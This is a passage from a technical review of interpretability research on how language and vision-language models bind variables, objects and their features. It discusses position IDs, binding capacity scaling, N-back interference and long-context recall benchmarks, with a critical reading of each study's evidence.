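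In programs with more arithmetic, the model more often reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers. When the researchers copied the earlier activation into a later layer, they recovered the right answer in 48% of the programs where the model had lost it, averaged over all program types. This is good evidence that the model had the answer at the earlier layer.

Chen and colleagues found that a model did better on loops than on the same steps written out line by line, such as four copies of "a, b = b, a + 1". In programs that update two variables, copying the outputs of two late MLPs from the loop version into the written-out version closed 83% of the gap in the right answer's score, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying attention outputs did much less. Attention heads can move a value from line to line, but here the difference arose mostly in what the MLPs did with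 the value.

### What a variable does in a program

Programmers also classify variables by what they do over a whole program. A "stepper" goes through a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" adds up contributions, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for eleven such roles in five general-purpose models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They labelled about 1.7 million variables automatically and tested probes on pairs of similar variables, only one of which had the role.

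The probes had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a constant guess. Giving the variables neutral names hardly affected the probes, so they didn't depend on names like "max" or "total".

The probes could detect a variable's role only after the assignment. The test was to distinguish a program from an edited version in which the variable no longer had its role. Accuracy was near chance at the variable's name but 79% to 92% at the end of the statement. We would expect this, since the name on the left comes before the expression that determines the role.

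But the probes also reacted to code that merely looked typical of a role. They usually scored the edited version lower than the original, yet still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables.

Vasson and colleagues then tried to control the roles while three Gemma models wrote code. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, each active only occasionally, and removed the features associated with a role. In Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared from 131 of 187 solutions, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random features did almost as well by that measure. So the features may affect the model's general ability to write working code, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them to decide what a variable should do.

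## Binding colours to shapes in vision-language models

Text introduces entities one after another, so a model can easily number them by order of mention. A picture shows all its objects at once, so if a model also gives these objects content-independent indices, it must base them on something other than order of mention.

A vision-language model has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. A further projection turns these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the words of the prompt.

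Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. Although the square's colour and shape occupy the same patches, the model still has to bind them, because each object covers several patches. It has to find the right patches and fetch their features without mixing in those of the other object.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied this with unfinished captions. For our image, the prompt would be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model should continue with "blue circle". Neither word is in the prompt, so the model can't search the image for either. The first version of the paper covered only Qwen2-VL-7B, but the final version (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) covered seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

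### From "red square" to "blue circle"

They call the indices position IDs, because each one stands for an object's place in the image. The model uses them in three stages:

1. At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads find the matching patches and copy the square's ID, "left", to those words.
2. At the last token, ID selection heads use this to select the ID of the object that the caption hasn't described, "right".
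3. Feature retrieval heads use "right" to find the circle's patches, and copy "blue" and "circle" from them.

Assouel and colleagues looked for the heads by patching their outputs from a second image, with the same prompt.

| Heads tested | Second image | Token patched | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Circle left, square right | "red square" | Red |
| ID selection | Circle left, square right | Last token | Red |
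| Feature retrieval | Red square left, green circle right | Last token | Green |

The correct answer is "blue" for both the original image and the one with the objects exchanged, so a head that carried the finished answer would leave the model's answer unchanged in the first two tests. If the head carries a position ID, the new ID leads the model back to the square, and the model repeats "red".

In Qwen2-VL, the retrieval heads are mostly in layers 12 to 16, the selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature heads in layers 20 to 27. The researchers also compared activations across many images. At the last token, their similarity followed the missing object's position most closely in layers 18 to 21 and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26, which fits the same sequence.

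The evidence from individual heads is weakest for the first stage, retrieval. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, patching the strongest retrieval head changed the logit difference between the two answers by less than 0.2, compared with more than 1 for the strongest selection head and more than 3 for the strongest feature head. Retrieval may be spread across many heads.

### Exchanging the position IDs

If feature retrieval heads match a position ID with the image patches, changing the IDs in the patches' keys should redirect the heads. Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a two-by-two grid and a prompt such as "In this image, the color of the circle is". They swapped the IDs of two objects by adding and subtracting an average difference, as Feng and Steinhardt did with names and countries, but they did this in the keys of the objects' patches. In our image, the patches of the red square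 would now match "right", so the model should answer that the circle is red.

The exchange worked 93% to 99% of the time in layers 21 to 28. It was far less effective in earlier layers, as expected if the model hasn't started to fetch features there. It was also far less effective when applied to all layers at once, which is harder to explain because they include layers 21 to 28. Perhaps changing the early keys disrupts other heads.

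Assouel and colleagues successfully made a similar exchange in six models by changing the keys before each model applied its rotary position embeddings. Because the rotation stayed the same, the IDs must be part of what the keys contain.

They then used computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals in realistic surroundings. Exchanging the IDs "left" and "right" redirected the answer more than 79% of the time in all seven models, whichever of the three groups of heads they changed. This figure is probably somewhat high, because they report the result for the best combination of edit strength and number of heads in each case.

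The models seem to use the same IDs in other tasks. The researchers took average IDs from the caption task and added them while the models answered questions such as which colour is directly to the left of a given object. Accuracy rose in the five models that had room to improve, which shows that the models use the same code for both tasks. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know where the right object is.

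### A reading order after all

"Left" could mean a fixed place in the image or a place relative to the other objects. To find out which, Assouel and colleagues moved a two-by-two group of objects around a larger grid so that one object always occupied the centre. In the Qwen models, the activations mostly followed the object's place within the group. If we moved our square and circle together into the right half of the image, the square would still be "left". This pattern was weaker in the LLaVA models.

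This makes a position ID rather like the order index in text. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list four objects in a two-by-two grid, it always went through their IDs in reading order, from left to right along the top row and then along the bottom one. With irregular arrangements, it only tended to do so.

An image has no reading order, but the model largely imposes one, perhaps partly because it receives the visual tokens row by row.

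### When objects share features

If we add a red circle and a blue square to our image, every colour and every shape occurs twice, so the model has to use both colour and shape to identify an object. Vision-language models make more binding errors in such images.

Assouel and colleagues found that the position IDs were also weaker in the confusing images, both at the words of the caption and at the last token. To test whether weak IDs cause the errors, they averaged the last-token activations from images with more distinct objects and the same target position. They inserted this average at layer 18 of Qwen2-VL-7B while the model processed the confusing images, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

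In the final version, Assouel and colleagues replaced only the outputs of the selection heads and tested four models. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap that the repair closed.

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, repaired IDs | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
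| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The repair gives the model the right position, so it should correct every error that comes only from selecting the wrong ID. It corrects some errors, which is good evidence that bad IDs cause part of the problem, but at least half of the gap remains in every model. The inserted average may be a poor substitute for a clean ID, especially in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which makes many errors even with distinct objects. The models may also select the right ID and then retrieve the wrong features.

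### Where the indices come from

A position ID could originate in the vision encoder or in the language model. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possible sources in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families.

The images contain three objects in a row or a column. An equivalent in our scene would have a green triangle between the red square and the blue circle, and the question would ask for the colour of the shape to the left of the triangle. Patching the last token in Qwen2-VL-7B transferred the position of the answer in layers 20 to 22 and the colour itself from layer 23 onwards. The other four models went through the same phases in their later layers.

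The researchers looked for the index earlier by training probes on the visual tokens as they leave the vision encoder, before the language model processes them. The probes identified an object's place almost perfectly. Although trained only on tokens that show objects, they also labelled the empty background above and below the square as "left", so their predictions formed strips across the image.

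Cui and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these strips. They made a mirror image, with the blue circle on the left and the red square on the right. They replaced the original image's whole square strip with the one from the mirror image, and did the same for the circle. Each object stayed in its original place, but its tokens came from an image in which it was on the other side.

Qwen2-VL-7B now gave the colour of the wrong object, "blue" in our example. The exchange had this effect on the vision encoder's output and in the language model up to layer 24. Exchanging only the object tokens, without the background, didn't reliably change the answer.

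### What the language model adds

The researchers next removed the vision encoder's information about order. They replaced each object's tokens with tokens from an image of that object alone in the middle, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after the replacement. Chance is 0.33.

| Model | Coloured squares | Coloured shapes | Everyday objects |
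|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

The first three models lose a lot of accuracy but mostly stay above chance. Some of the loss may come from the edit, since it combines tokens from separate images in a way the encoder never does.

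After the encoder's information was removed, swapping only the objects' tokens in layers 11 to 20 did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. The language model had therefore built its own index and stored it on the objects' tokens. Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of the index and the language model is a backup. The language model's index contains almost only relative position, while the encoder's tokens contain both relative and absolute position.

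Pixtral-12B is an exception, because exchanging strips changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where its own index appears after the removal. It seems to always rely on the backup, which may be why it does so badly on these simple images. In Gemma-3-4B, exchanging strips in the encoder's output had no effect on vertical arrangements. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the exchange had an effect only from layer 1 of the language model, but this probably still reflects the vision encoder, which also feeds information directly into the early layers.

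The importance of the background seems to conflict with the earlier result that changing the keys of the objects' own patches is enough. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in several late layers at once, and they identified the object by its shape. A question about what is to the left of something may depend more on the layout of the whole image. Nobody has run both interventions on the same question.

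### Photographs

Cui and colleagues also tried to correct errors on photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. They asked the models whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it, and added the probes' directions to all the visual tokens. When they chose the best strength separately for each photograph, this corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions.

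In fairer tests, which used a strength chosen in advance on other photographs, the method corrected 22% to 38% of the failures, and random directions corrected 0% to 19%. Each test included only 21 to 41 failures.

It is also unclear why the method works. The researchers describe it as amplifying information about order, but their formula adds the same vectors to every visual token. Adding the same "left" and "right" vectors to both the square and the circle doesn't by itself increase the difference between them. The experiment supports the claim that these directions matter in photographs, but it doesn't show how they matter.

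### Pointing to one object at a time

People can avoid mixing up objects by attending to them one by one. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also helps models.

They first found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representation of a red square partly resembles those of a red circle and a blue square, which likely explains the errors. When the model searched for a target among many shapes, it attended mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. If the words "red square" partly match three of the four objects in our crowded image, the model may well retrieve a blurred position ID.

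A model that points writes down the coordinates of each object in turn. For our original image, it would give the position, shape and colour of the square, then those of the circle, and then the answer. In Molmo-7B, which was trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates, and the effect was strongest in layer 19.

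Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point before answering and another to answer directly. Both versions learned to tell whether an image of 50 objects contained a single target. When the test images contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version remained accurate.

After training on counting tasks with at most ten objects, the pointing version also did well on 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. This comparison is less informative because the direct version's training included no answers above ten, so it may have limited its answers to that range.

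Pointing seems to reduce binding errors on these tasks, but both versions struggled to count objects in photographs. The training also requires a written list of coordinates for every example, which the researchers think is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

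## How many bindings a model can hold

A model that handles two or three pairs without error may still fail on a long list. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tried to measure this limit. They define capacity as the number of pairs at which recall falls to the midpoint between its single-pair level and chance.

The paper is a preprint from a company, Efficient Computation. Each prompt lists some entities with a one-token task for each, then asks for the task of one entity. The model is right if it scores the correct task above every other task in the pool, and random guessing succeeds 4% of the time. A model's capacity is the number of pairs at which its recall falls halfway from its one-pair level to chance. For example, if a model is right 96% of the time with one pair, the halfway level is 50%, and if its recall falls to 50% with twelve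 pairs, its capacity is twelve.

A model could reach a capacity of about two without binding anything. If it guessed among the listed tasks without registering whose they were, it would be right 50% of the time with two pairs and 33% with three. The lowest capacities in the study, 3 and 4, are only just above that. But the weaker models do bind something. With eight pairs, four models with capacities below eight were right 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

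### Capacity and model size

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured full recall curves, with up to 64 pairs, for twelve models of up to 3 billion parameters. For the eleven whose capacity fell within that range, the best fit was

K₅₀ = cN^0.82

where K₅₀ is the capacity, N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. The fitted line works out at about 11 pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 27 for one with 3 billion.

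The exponent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so capacity could also grow in direct proportion to size. The eleven models come from only four families, and the researchers chose this formula after seeing the data.

The formula also depends on the task. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, it would predict that accuracy falls about halfway to chance at around twenty pairs, but in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments that model was almost always right with twenty groups. It was instruction-tuned and read ordinary sentences, whereas most of the models on the fitted line had no instruction tuning and read bare lists.

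A second, coarser set of measurements covers 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters. In this set, capacity is the length of the shortest tested list on which recall is below the halfway level.

| Models | Versions | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Base model and three stages of post-training | 16, 16, 16, 16 |

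The researchers only had enough entities for lists of up to 24 pairs, so a score of 24 means the model's true capacity is at least 24. Statisticians call this censoring. It affects Qwen2.5-3B, OLMo-1-7B and OPT-6.7B. It can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the 3B model, because the true gap between them is at least as large as the measured one.

OLMo-2's constant score suggests that post-training doesn't change capacity much. But a measure this coarse could easily miss an improvement like the one arithmetic training produced on the box task.

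Pythia's results are hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts a sixteenfold increase from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The two sets of measurements also differ for individual models. OPT-1.3B has a capacity of 10 in the coarse set and 38 in the other. Three GPT-2 models have a capacity of 3 in the coarse set, but when the researchers measured the family again with new code, its recall of a single pair was too poor for them to calculate a capacity. They attribute this to an unidentified difference between the measuring procedures.

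### Old and new training recipes

Ravulapalli and Chadha also divided the models in the coarse set by age. The median capacity was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. The difference remained statistically significant when they treated each family as a single data point.

Size explains at least part of this gap. Eight of the twelve newer models have about 7 billion parameters, while fourteen of the seventeen older ones have fewer than 3 billion. The only older models close to 7 billion are OPT-6.7B, which has a capacity of at least 24, and Pythia-6.9B, which has a capacity of 4. Pythia may therefore be an unusually weak family.

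Among the eleven smaller models with full recall curves, the researchers found no clear effect of recipe after accounting for size. Only three of those models are recent, so the comparison could have missed a real effect. Even a clear difference would not identify the cause, because old and new models differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture.

### What the midpoint leaves out

Users usually need a model to be right far more than half the time. Two models with the same midpoint can differ greatly in how many pairs they recall reliably, because recall may fall gradually in one and steeply in the other.

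Ravulapalli and Chadha describe each recall curve with a logistic formula:

r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K₅₀)^β)

Here r is the retention, which is the share of the model's single-pair performance above chance that remains with K pairs. The slope β measures how steeply recall falls. Solving for the number of pairs at which retention reaches a level q gives

K_q = K₅₀ × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

For 75% retention, (1 − q)/q is 1/3. With a midpoint of 10 and a slope of 1, the model retains 75% at 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3 pairs. The table compares this with the result for a slope of 1.8, the steepest in the study.

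| Retention | Pairs, slope 1 | Pairs, slope 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 30 | 18.4 |

A model with a higher midpoint can even fall to 75% retention at fewer pairs than one with a lower midpoint. For example, a model with a midpoint of 15 and a slope of 1 falls to 75% at 5.0 pairs, sooner than a model with a midpoint of 10 and a slope of 1.8. In the measured models, higher midpoints tended to go with gentler slopes, so a large gain in the midpoint may bring a much smaller gain in reliable recall.

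Many tasks also require several bindings at once. Suppose a program needs ten values and the model recalls each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. But the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the errors coincide, and testing one pair at a time can't show where in that range it falls.

When Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated text between a list of eight pairs and the question, the range of scores across eight models fell from 27–96% to 10–31%. The models with the highest capacities did not consistently hold up better than the others.

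Filler also lowers recall by a median of 14 percentage points when the list has only one pair, so its effect on capacity depends on the baseline. Filler roughly halves capacity when the baseline is the original single-pair score, but leaves the median capacity almost unchanged when the baseline is the single-pair score with filler. The second comparison shows that filler lowers recall at all list lengths without making long lists harder relative to short ones.

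### Finding an item and using it

A recall curve doesn't show whether a model failed to store a pair or failed to retrieve it. Suppose a model scores as if it were recalling the answer half the time and guessing otherwise. It might have stored every pair but retrieved only half of them, or stored only half and retrieved all of those. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that both cases can produce exactly the same curve.

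*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) examines the internals of 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models perform N-back, a task psychologists use to test human working memory. Each model reads 24 letters and labels each one as matching or not matching the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "t, r, t" is a match.

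The N-back task is related to binding because a model must associate letters with positions, but it doesn't measure how many pairs a model can hold. The text always contains 24 letters, and a larger N only increases the distance to the relevant one.

Performance fell as N increased. Gong measured it with d′, the distance between the model's responses to matches and its responses to non-matches, in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell them apart. The median d′ fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back. Most errors came from lures, letters that repeat an earlier one at the wrong distance. In 2-back, the models accepted a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

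A model might accept a lure because its attention spreads from the target letter to neighbouring ones. It might also attend to the target but mix in information about other letters when it decides. Gong calls these the precision and interference accounts.

Gong used activation patching to identify the attention heads most important for the task, then checked where the top five attended when the model missed a real match. They usually attended to the target. The median share of misses in which they attended elsewhere was 16% for 2-back and 7% for 3-back. In the other misses, the heads' output sometimes already indicated the wrong answer, while at other times it indicated the right one but later layers failed to preserve it.

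By contrast, when a model accepted a lure, the heads attended more to a neighbour of the target, usually the lure, over 90% of the time. Gong explains that the heads search for the current letter, so they find the lure. The model then has to use the lure's position to reject it.

The activations contained that position. In 2-back, a probe could separate matches from lures almost perfectly, and it correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures that the model had accepted as matches. The models' own answers separated the two little better than chance. However, the later layers may not be able to use the information that a probe finds.

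### Removing the other letters

Gong then changed the models' activations. The table gives the median effect on d′ for 2-back to 4-back.

| Intervention | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from every item except the target | +0.60 |
| Do the same with random directions | −0.03 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with their average | −0.93 |

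Removing the other letters' information reduced false alarms from 23% to 9% and barely changed how often the models recognised real matches. Gong concludes that models can find the right item but have trouble reading it out because other items interfere.

The large improvement from removing letters is weaker evidence against the precision account than it looks, because that account also predicts an improvement. The experimenter has to know which item is the target in order to blur all the others, and the blurring makes the task easier. If attention wrongly landed on a lure, the model would read a blurred letter and be less likely to report a match.

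The sharpening results are better evidence against that account. When Gong changed the attention of every head at once, sharpening it worked best in only 2 of 30 cases, while making it slightly less sharp worked best in 19. The heads' attention to the target during misses also supports the interference account.

But this evidence about heads is weaker in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the top heads attended elsewhere in 68% of misses for 2-back and 51% for 3-back. Disabling the top ten heads reduced its d′ by only 0.21, compared with about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models. Larger models seem to use more heads to find the target, so examining only five may miss some of the heads involved.

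Removing the other letters still raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ for 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong cautions that the account of individual heads may not apply above 14 billion parameters. The benefit of removing this interference grew with size in these models, but nobody has tested whether that continues in larger ones.

### Possible causes of the limit

Blurred order indices are one possible cause of the errors, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found weak position signals in the middle of long lists. If these weak signals were the cause, wrong answers should often come from neighbouring pairs. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's seven-model comparison, they came from neighbours no more often than expected by chance, though a pair's place in the list did help predict whether the model would get it wrong. The overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to that prediction.

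So a pair's position matters, though perhaps not because the models confuse neighbouring indices. These texts had 256 tokens of filler before the question, and the models recalled the earliest pairs best, so the results may differ from those for an ordinary list. A more direct test would replace the index at the last token with a clean one whenever the model is about to make a mistake. Assouel and colleagues made a similar repair in vision-language models, and it corrected only some of the errors.

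Other research supports the idea that items interfere with each other. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in every one, earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than later information disrupted recall of earlier information. The wrong answers often repeated early items. This suggests that items compete, but it doesn't show whether they compete while the model locates the right item or afterward.

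Gong's method could distinguish these possibilities for lists of pairs. If the heads attend to the right task when the model gives a wrong answer, the error occurs later. If they attend to another entity's task, the model has failed to find the pair, perhaps because of a blurred index.

The training data may determine how severe either problem becomes. Gong also trained small transformers on N-back alone. Those with two layers and learned position codes kept d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 from 1-back to 6-back, so a transformer doesn't need to be large to avoid the decline. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a transformer with 5 million parameters directly on their task, and it learned to hold about 3.7 pairs. Their formula for pretrained models gives a meaningless capacity of 0.14 pairs at that size, so it can't extend to models that small.

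Specialised training proves that a network can learn a task, but not that training on ordinary text limits pretrained models. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train models of the same size and design on different kinds of text, using the same amount of data and computing. They could then compare the full recall curves and use the interventions above to see whether the better training had made the index more precise or reduced interference.

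Such a test should also pad the shorter lists, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not, so some of the decline they measured could come from length alone.

### Recall in frontier models

The limits of these small models don't apply to current frontier models. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on lists of 10 to 7,000 facts about how strongly drugs act on their targets. The model recalled every fact it was asked about, even when 7,000 facts filled 97.5% of its context window. By the halfway definition, its capacity on this task is therefore more than 7,000.

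Many of the facts were easy to confuse. For example, one gave the strength of the drug erlotinib against the protein EGFR and another gave its strength against HER2, so the drug's name alone couldn't identify the right number. However, the model may have found the right record by matching words, because each question specified the drug, target and test.

Zahn and Chana promote storing facts in an external database instead of the prompt, and they expected recall to decline. This makes the perfect scores more convincing, though they asked only 20 questions per condition. A model that was right 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of answering all 20 correctly. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0% with 3,000 facts.

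A model may also have trouble combining facts that it can recall individually. On questions that required several steps through the stored facts, accuracy was 31.6% with the facts in the prompt and 78.9% with Zahn and Chana's database.

MRCR, a test from OpenAI, measures recall in much longer texts. It hides up to eight identical requests in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The model can tell the requests apart only by their order.

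*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the version with eight requests. GPT-5.2 averaged 88% on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but 47% when the range extended to a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85% to 50%. The averages over the longer range include the shorter texts, so both models must have averaged even lower on texts longer than 128,000 tokens. For models that can't accept a million tokens, the researchers cut out the middle of the text, which may have removed some of the replies.

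Newer models do much better, at least by their developer's own measurements. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, these are the scores on a later version of the test, again with eight requests:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. A model that reasons in writing can list the matching requests before it answers, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha measured only the next token. MRCR also varies the length of the text but keeps the number of requests at eight, so its scores can't show how many bindings Astra can hold.
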